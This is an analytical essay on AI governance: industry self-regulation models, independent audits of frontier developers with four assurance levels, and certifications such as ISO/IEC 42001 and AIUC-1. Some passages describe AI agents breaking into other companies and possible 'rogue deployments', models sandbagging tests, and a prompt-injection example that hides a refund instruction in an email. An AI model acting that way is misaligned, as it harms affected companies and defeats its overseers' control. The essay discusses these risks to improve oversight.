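A simple count of pounds emitted would have been misleading, because chemicals differ so much in toxicity. King and Lenox therefore divided the emissions of each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that a company must report to the authorities. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also had to allow for the fact that big plants pollute more. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

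E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here *s* is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are fitted to the data. If *E* is the plant's actual emissions, then *E* − *E\** measures how much dirtier or cleaner the plant was than similar plants.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members' rate of improvement increased after 1990 while members' did not.

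Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. A company might have joined because it expected trouble cutting its pollution, and this would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later version of the work, tries to correct for this by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, pressure from local politicians in New Jersey to clean up a Dow Chemical plant there might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. If Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member plant too, for reasons that have little to do with Louisiana, so that plant's later pollution would be better evidence of what membership does.

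They applied this method, along with a second one based on earlier membership of the trade association, to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners had joined polluted 15.9% more, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants whose owners had not. For comparison, the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The exact figure is uncertain, because the working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. Neither version found that members cut pollution faster than others on average.

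The programme covered more than pollution, and King and Lenox thought that members might have done better in other areas. Members' plants appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants over the same years, although the estimates vary widely with the statistical method. The exchange of safety advice may have been useful even though the pollution code was weak.

By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

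From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification. To test the effect of this change, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Preliminary results from this work showed no significant change in members' emissions relative to other plants, possibly because a certifier can confirm that a company has a sound system for managing pollution without requiring it to pollute less.

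### Would peer review work in AI?

Both industries had suffered a disaster and knew that the public would blame them collectively, so shared fate alone cannot explain why INPO seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who noted that INPO had fewer members, that regulation limited competition between utilities, and that the NRC stood behind it like a "gorilla in the closet". They suspect that self-regulation needs explicit penalties from well-informed outsiders.

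Responsible Care also differed from INPO in belonging to a trade association, which was founded to protect chemical companies from harmful regulation and could defend the industry's reputation through publicity as well as cleaner plants. INPO does not lobby or campaign for nuclear power. For similar reasons, the Oil Spill Commission wanted any safety body for offshore drilling to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby.

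A catastrophe caused by one developer's model could bring harsh laws for all AI companies, but a smaller failure might send that developer's customers to a competitor. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s had little to gain from outcompeting utilities in other states, whereas AI developers race each other to release models. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that this race has already led some developers to weaken their safety commitments.

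The small number of companies is more encouraging. Thomas expects a body for frontier developers to have perhaps a dozen members, fewer than INPO. Most of the leading American developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on managing risk, although Elon Musk's xAI had not joined by April 2026. Members of a small group can watch each other closely, but each absent company also matters more. If a company outside the group can release models sooner by skipping the reviews, the members will be tempted to leave.

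AI most resembles Responsible Care in its penalties. The Forum has no legal authority, and no developer has to belong. Insurers could help, as they do in nuclear power, but Thomas is doubtful. Cyber insurers struggled for years because data about computer systems is secret and quickly goes out of date. Their recent progress came mostly from making customers adopt basic precautions. Such precautions would not show whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

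The United States also has no federal AI regulator with anything like the NRC's power to shut down a plant. If an AI version of INPO found a dangerous model, it could complain to the developer's chief executive and tell the other members, but it would have no such regulator to report the developer to if the model were released anyway.

AI would also be harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. INPO reviews a limited number of fixed sites with a few well-known designs. The Oil Spill Commission thought that a version of INPO for offshore drilling would need changes because drilling methods and locations vary so much. AI models and the tests for them change faster than drilling methods do, so a visit every two years would miss most of what mattered.

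### An industry regulator under government supervision

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes to add the missing penalties and regulator by copying American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Firms must join it to trade securities for customers, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or ban it permanently, and the firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to the courts.

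The SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Major rule changes need the SEC's approval after a period for public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Under Thomas's proposal for AI, Congress would set up a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry regulator. The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. The Frontier Model Forum would be the industry regulator and would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Developers would fund the Forum, which would allow it to pay market salaries. They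 could also lend it safety researchers to help write the audit rules.

Suppose a new model scored above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and send the Forum the results before release. If the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, it could face a fine, and the Forum could suspend the model. The supervising agency might also be able to go to court if the Forum did nothing.

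This arrangement would meet several of the conditions that Responsible Care failed. It would also move away from peer review as INPO practices it, because the Forum might use its own staff or outside auditors to examine companies. Competitors would help write the rules but might not inspect each other.

Supervision matters a great deal. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to see the danger in their mortgage investments. Regulators like FINRA have also had failures. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept their profit margins wide by largely avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, and the SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the regulator's governing boards. FINRA later created an office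 for whistleblowers in response to Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas argues that regulators could watch a dozen AI developers far more closely than thousands of brokers.

### Cartels, secrets and antitrust law

The Nasdaq case shows that when competitors write rules together, the rules may protect the companies that wrote them. Large AI developers could agree on tests that smaller companies could not afford, or delay each other's products and claim to be acting out of caution. Thomas thinks the first risk is small because a company that can spend billions of dollars on training a model can also pay for compliance. That is plausible for the largest developers but less so for a newcomer just above the threshold. Public comment and a supervising agency would help if the agency had staff who could tell useful tests from pointless ones.

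Trade secrets are a more immediate problem for peer review. An engineer who spends two weeks inside a rival's laboratory could learn how it trains its models and would take that knowledge back to work. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but utilities that run similar reactors have fewer secrets to protect than AI companies do. The new reactor companies' worries suggest that even INPO finds secrets harder to protect when designs differ. The US official in charge of offshore drilling likewise warned that oil companies might not want inspectors to see their proprietary technology.

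AI companies could reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive inspections to the industry body's permanent staff and asking competitors' engineers only to test models from the outside, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models. But those engineers would then see little of how a company makes its decisions.

Antitrust law also limits cooperation, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. King and Lenox note that it often restricts how far a trade association can punish its members, which is partly why Responsible Care was so lenient. Utilities have less to fear from antitrust law than oil companies do, because the government already regulates utilities heavily. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* also makes this comparison.

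The Oil Spill Commission expected oil executives to want assurances that their joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers would probably want the same assurances. Thomas argues that each developer will keep giving up some safety to stay competitive until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

Companies that only share test methods or warn each other about dangerous flaws probably run less antitrust risk. The risk is higher for a body that punishes members or makes them all delay a release, because such rules can resemble an agreement to limit supply. Brokerage firms can follow common rules through FINRA, their self-regulatory body, because Congress wrote that system into law, and an AI body with similar powers would probably need similar legislation.

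## Audits of AI developers by independent organisations

Independent auditing avoids two of the main problems with peer review, because an auditor that builds no models has little use for a developer's trade secrets, and a developer can hire one without making an agreement with its competitors. Its most active advocate is probably the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI was founded on the idea that AI companies should not assess their own work.

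In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that hopes to run some pilot audits and leave most auditing to others. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. AVERI set out its plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test AI models and would probably gain work if developers adopted the plan. But the plan would also hold these organisations to stricter rules on independence than they face now.

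### Confidential evidence and public conclusions

Some evidence, such as the layout of a developer's security systems, would help a thief if the developer published it. Under the proposal, an auditor would study such evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

A developer's own reviewers can see the same evidence as an independent auditor, but Brundage et al. worry that people who work closely together suppress their doubts and that launch dates push safety staff to approve a model too early. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and spread good practice, though this could become a problem if a developer regards its safeguards as a trade secret.

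Another argument for audits is commercial. A developer that spends money on safety is at a disadvantage if customers cannot tell it apart from a careless one that makes the same claims for much less. A credible audit would help the careful developer prove its claims, and would spare customers such as hospitals and banks from running their own tests. Brundage and colleagues doubt that customer demand alone can make auditing universal, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may gain from cutting corners. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for areas such as health and defence.

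The proposal has eight design principles for audits. Auditors should be independent experts, cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, and have deep but secure access. They should also follow a rigorous method, keep up with changes, state how much assurance the audit gives, and write a report that outsiders can understand.

### The stages of an audit

A developer about to release a model might say that it cannot reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The auditor and the developer first agree on the *scope*, meaning which risks and systems the audit will cover. This example concerns deliberate misuse, one of four kinds of risk in the proposal. The others are unintended harm, such as a model deleting important files; theft of models or data; and harm that grows out of people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this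 list against 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it left out only incidents that were fairly minor or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. They deliberately excluded slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

A developer can easily get a good report by narrowing the scope of its audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so it has an interest in strict standards that it already meets, but the warning is sound. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and to widen the scope if they find something worrying.

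The *terms of engagement* set out what the auditor may examine, what it may publish and what happens if the two sides disagree. Developers now usually negotiate these terms case by case and in secret, and some do not name the evaluators they used. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a first standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on the result. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". The auditor should write down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results.

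The auditor next needs *access*. For the cyberattack claim, it would want the developer's own test records and the model itself, with its safety filters off as well as on because the filters might fail. The developer could limit leaks by having auditors work at its offices or on its laptops, or by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

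Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would give auditors the access Chiodo says they need, but auditors who regularly socialise with staff may find it hard to criticise them.

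During *fieldwork*, the auditor runs its own tests, tries to get past the safeguards, repeats some of the developer's tests and interviews staff. It must keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to answer them. The auditor can hide marked text in the questions to detect later whether a model was trained on them. It should also check that the model it tested is the one the public will use.

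The developer can then point out mistakes in the draft and supply missing evidence. The auditor records the developer's objections and how it dealt with them, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. Brundage and colleagues also expect developers to fix some problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but readers of the final report may not learn how serious the problems were when the audit began.

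In its conclusion, the auditor says whether it agrees with the claim, how confident it is and why, and what it could not examine. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. The public gets a summary or redacted version, and the auditor attests that any summary is fair.

Critics expect redaction to cause problems. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving the right to withhold information has already failed on safety. This seems too harsh, since a report on cyberattacks could contain working instructions for one. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company does. Under the plan, such disputes would go to an arbitrator or, eventually, a standards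 body, which is safer than letting the developer decide.

An audit's conclusion should expire when any condition it depends on changes materially, so the report should list those conditions, such as the model version and the filter settings. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to check the public product for changes every day. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a conclusion. If the threshold is too low, developers that constantly adjust their products would almost never have a valid audit.

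### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing to permanent surveillance. The readiness dates are their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff ignoring written policy; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
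| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for models that underperform on purpose; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
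| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of models' inner workings; review of major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
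| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice entry to buildings | Several separate audit teams; hardware inspection; surprise visits; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

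An AAL-1 report on the cyberattack claim might say that the auditors tested the model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help. That report could be true even if a more skilled team would have found such evidence in a day. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions' standards would not count work at this level as an audit, but they include it because it is still better evidence than a company's own report.

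At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. They progressively drop that assumption at AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 uses a standard of proof taken from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer, defined as one whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They also recommend that the companies closest to the front aim for AAL-2 in the near term. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is still small for a company that spends billions on computing.

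Technology limits audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 more than money does. An auditor at these levels must show that the company's disclosures omit nothing important. This is hard because an employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Researchers are working on the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

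### Whether AAL-2 arrived in 2026

The nearest thing to an AAL-2 audit so far is probably a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they produce before answering. METR also learned how the companies used the models internally. In its June progress report, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

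The pilot had some features of AAL-2, notably access to internal models and coverage of how companies used them. But the assessment lasted only four weeks and covered only the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. An AAL-2 audit would take months and would also examine whether each company followed its own safety policies. No published review appears to carry the AAL-2 label. Such audits were forecast to become feasible by mid-2026, and the pilot suggests that this forecast was roughly right about access but optimistic about duration and scope.

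Since then, developers have mostly made promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so one company could keep its promise with an AAL-2 audit and another with a week of friendly testing. Brookings (2026) also asks, in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, how to make evaluators' results useful now that key companies have promised them access.

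### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

Most outside assessments in 2025 tested a single model. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assess the whole company, including its other models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions about safety. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may have trained a model without telling the auditor. Examining how managers make decisions helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else.

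Their main reason is that an auditor can be right about the part it examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* happens when an auditor examines a company's best-known or best-behaved system and misses a more dangerous one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Even the most thorough audit of ChatGPT could have missed this danger. METR, which had looked at internal models, had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without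 human knowledge.

*Configuration drift* occurs when a system changes after an auditor has tested it. For example, an auditor confirms a company's claim that its assistant gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. A week later, customers complain that the assistant refuses too many harmless questions, so the company relaxes a filter and also lets the assistant search the web. The underlying model is the same, but the audited figure may now be wrong.

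Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse to plan a burglary but answer separate questions about a make of lock, a street's layout and the hours when a shop is empty. An agent that can combine the answers and use other software may do something that no single answer would have allowed. Conversely, a model that looks alarming by itself may be fairly safe behind strong controls.

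The last error is a *boundary mismatch* in security. A developer might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and constant monitoring, but store the model on poorly guarded servers. A thief who copied the model could run it without the public service's filters. This is a realistic worry, since thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

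These cases strongly support looking beyond the model, but they do not show how an auditor should combine a red-team result, a server inspection and an interview about office culture into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a standard method for this, perhaps based on the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Until then, an opinion on a whole company may be broader but vaguer than one on a single model.

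### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, sees a smaller role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors "where appropriate" but does not cover wider auditing. The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but cannot replace them.

An outside assessor may be asked only to confirm the developer's work. For example, if a model scored just below the danger threshold on a test of its ability to do AI research alone, the assessor could run the test again. According to the Forum, repeat tests often reveal mistakes in the original, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question. The assessor can also review the test's design, for example to check whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only knowledge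 of biology.

Other assessors test the model with their own methods, which may expose problems that the developer's methods would always miss. A third group mainly lends the developer expertise or extra staff, for instance in classified subjects. This work may make a model safer, but it is closer to consultancy than an audit because the assessor is not checking a claim.

The Forum would match the depth of an external assessment to the danger a model poses. Confirming a few results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while one near or above a threshold might also need independent testing. This is sensible, and Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should complement internal work and vary in depth. They differ from the Forum on who should control the audits. The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, so a developer can leave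 them out when it expects unwelcome findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more control over what they examine and eventually making auditing universal.

### Could audits become a box-ticking exercise?

Financial auditors followed detailed rules and still failed to prevent the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments firm Wirecard. AI auditors could have the same trouble. Once companies know what the auditor will measure, they can improve their results without improving safety. Standards bodies also tend to take years to update their rules, while models change within months. In CDT's view, a badly built system of assessment could easily overlook the most important sources of risk.

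Brundage and colleagues argue that the rules should set the goals of an audit but let the methods change. Auditors would keep their test questions secret, try to break safeguards in ways that aren't on any checklist, and judge whether a test resembles real use. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, and watchdogs to publish figures on audit quality, such as how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

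Brundage and colleagues admit that flexible rules let a developer choose an auditor whose methods suit it. A bigger weakness is that auditors have little to audit against. Existing regulations, they note, generally require a developer to have some safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. Better audit methods would not fill that gap. They want experts to write better criteria where the existing ones fall short, but this work has barely begun.

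### Are there enough auditors?

The Forum found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments in 2025, and demand has grown since. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, and wants public, standardised testing tools to help close the gap.

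Auditing AI developers requires an unusual mixture of skills. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Desai adds that technical testers know how models behave and traditional auditors know how to examine a company's controls, but neither kind of expertise qualifies someone for the other job. Many people who know frontier AI well also own shares in the companies that build it.

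Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, such as a biologist to judge a test on pathogens, and take responsibility for the whole report. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company under audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company could do a narrow technical job. Brundage and colleagues accept these compromises on independence because a stricter rule might leave too few people to do the work.

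To increase the supply, they propose a training and accreditation programme with separate qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They hope to recruit academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also calls for a new body to provide accreditation and funding.

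Legal risk could deter auditors from examining the most dangerous models. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, which would usually have far less money to defend itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. They would not give auditors complete immunity, because that could leave nobody liable for a careless audit.

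Training auditors takes time, and Brundage warns that, as demand grows, they must not turn out "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. How serious the shortage is depends on what governments require. Only a handful of companies are advanced enough to need AAL-2 under the proposal, and METR examined four of them in one exercise, although only for one kind of risk. A few more organisations of that quality might be enough for the leading developers, but not if dozens of countries each required their own audits of every company that builds a powerful model.

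## Certification for companies that build or use ordinary AI systems

Most companies that work with AI, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' notes or a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, can buy a certificate today. It is usually issued under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. These companies have little use for a $300,000 audit that checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

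### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, jobs, records and routine checks a company uses to run part of its business. A certified company has an AI policy and people responsible for carrying it out. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects problems. The standard covers both companies that build AI and those that only use it.

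For the applicant-ranking software, a certifier can confirm that the firm considered the risk of unfair rankings, decided how to measure it and assigned someone to do so. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how far the software may favour one group over another. Suppose the firm decides to tolerate a large gap between men and women, records its reasons and checks the gap every month. The certifier might question that decision, but the firm could still have a working management system and an unfair product. The certificate also does not give buyers results by sex and race, which New York City requires employers to publish for such tools.

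ISO (2025), in its summary of the rules for certifiers, describes certifying that an organisation "responsibly manages" challenges such as ethics, data quality and risk. Software buyers could easily take this to mean, mistakenly, that the software is safe.

### From application to certificate

The stages of the audit come mostly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind.

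The company and the certifier first agree on the scope, which may be the whole company or only one product line. The certifier then works out how many days the audit needs. Binding rules on audit time make it harder for a certifier to win customers by promising an implausibly short audit.

In Stage 1, the auditor mainly reads documents to find out whether the company is ready. For the applicant-ranking firm, these would include its AI policy, risk and impact assessments, list of chosen controls and internal audit results. If the firm has not yet done an internal audit, it has time to do one before Stage 2, which typically follows one to three months later, according to startiso's *Module 5*, an online course.

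In stage 2, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick a recent update to the ranking software, ask for the test results and the name of the person who approved it, and then interview that person. If the approver has never seen the test results, the written procedure isn't working. The auditor can check only a sample of such decisions and, in a large company, only a sample of sites.

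The auditor records each failure to meet the standard as a *nonconformity*. The company has to correct serious ones before it gets a certificate, but needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.

Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier does a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. It can also make special visits, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

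### Who checks the certifiers

A certificate is worth little if the certifier doesn't understand AI, so ISO/IEC (2025) set extra requirements for certifiers in a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It covers the technical knowledge auditors need, conflicts of interest, the use of outside experts, confidentiality, complaints and appeals. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that specific rules on staff competence are needed because the market is new.

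ANAB, the American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, came out in July 2025, so the earliest accredited certifiers started work before there was an international standard specific to AI certification.

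All this makes two certifiers more likely to reach the same verdict on the same company. But a certifier with excellent technical staff and no conflicts of interest still certifies only the management system.

### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and the testing of AI agents

American companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the seller's controls over its information systems. The criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report covers whether they operated effectively (Mondaq, *AI in SOC 2 Audits*). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which developed SOC 2, is seeking feedback on proposed changes to the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

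A seller could have a clean SOC 2 report and still offer an AI agent that is easy to fool with *prompt injection*, an attack that hides commands in material an AI system reads. For example, if an agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds, someone could get money from it by hiding the instruction "refund this customer $500" in an email.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), deals with failures of this kind. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch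 in early 2027.

Companies can already get AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certification separately. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm authorised to assess companies against the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to put forward. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help to fill them. AIUC then attacks the agent with test scenarios based on real incidents, checking for invented facts, leaked data, harmful answers, unsafe use of other software and vulnerability to prompt injections. Finally, an audit firm such as Schellman examines the evidence against more than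 50 controls, and AIUC issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts 12 months, but AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified seller. If the refund agent's maker gave it access to customers' bank details in March, a yearly audit might not detect the change until December. Quarterly tests should detect it by June, but the agent could issue many bad refunds before then.

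| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How a company manages AI | A company's controls over its information systems | Particular AI agents and the controls around them |
| Who issues the result | A certifier, ideally an accredited one | An independent accountant | AIUC, using an audit firm's evidence |
| Repeat checks | At least yearly | A new report, usually each year | Tests every three months and a yearly audit |
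| Main gap for a buyer | Whether a product is safe or fair | Whether an AI agent misbehaves | Agents and uses outside the chosen scope |

AIUC-1 goes further than the other two because it includes tests of what the product does. Its weakness is that AIUC has so many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, which outside bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls it is judging. Schellman, which works only as an assessor, says that AIUC helps companies develop missing safeguards and then tests those safeguards.

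AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which to certify. The seller also picks its own auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### Why insurers want such evidence

An insurer that covers an AI agent needs to estimate how likely the agent is to cause a loss. Car insurers can use decades of accident records, but AI agents are too new to have such a history and change too often for last year's record to predict much. Test results can partly replace that history. If one agent obeys 2 in 1,000 malicious emails and another obeys 200, the insurer can charge the company using the second agent more, or refuse to cover it.

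An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones would have to charge them about the same. Careful companies would find this expensive and might go without cover, leaving the insurer with the riskiest customers. Certification helps the insurer tell them apart. It also helps after the sale, because the insurer can make cover depend on regular retests.

AIUC has raised $40 million for this business. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports the company's premise that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, and argues that insurance premiums will make companies more careful sooner than any framework document will. That may be true for companies whose customers insist on insurance. But Neely, a business adviser, offers no data on whether insured agents cause fewer losses, and cyber insurers' long struggles are a reason for doubt.

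AIUC's founders argue that insurance answers the charge of conflicting interests, because AIUC would lose money on claims if it certified dangerous agents. This is a better incentive than most certifiers have, since a certifier that only collects fees loses nothing directly when a certified company fails. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

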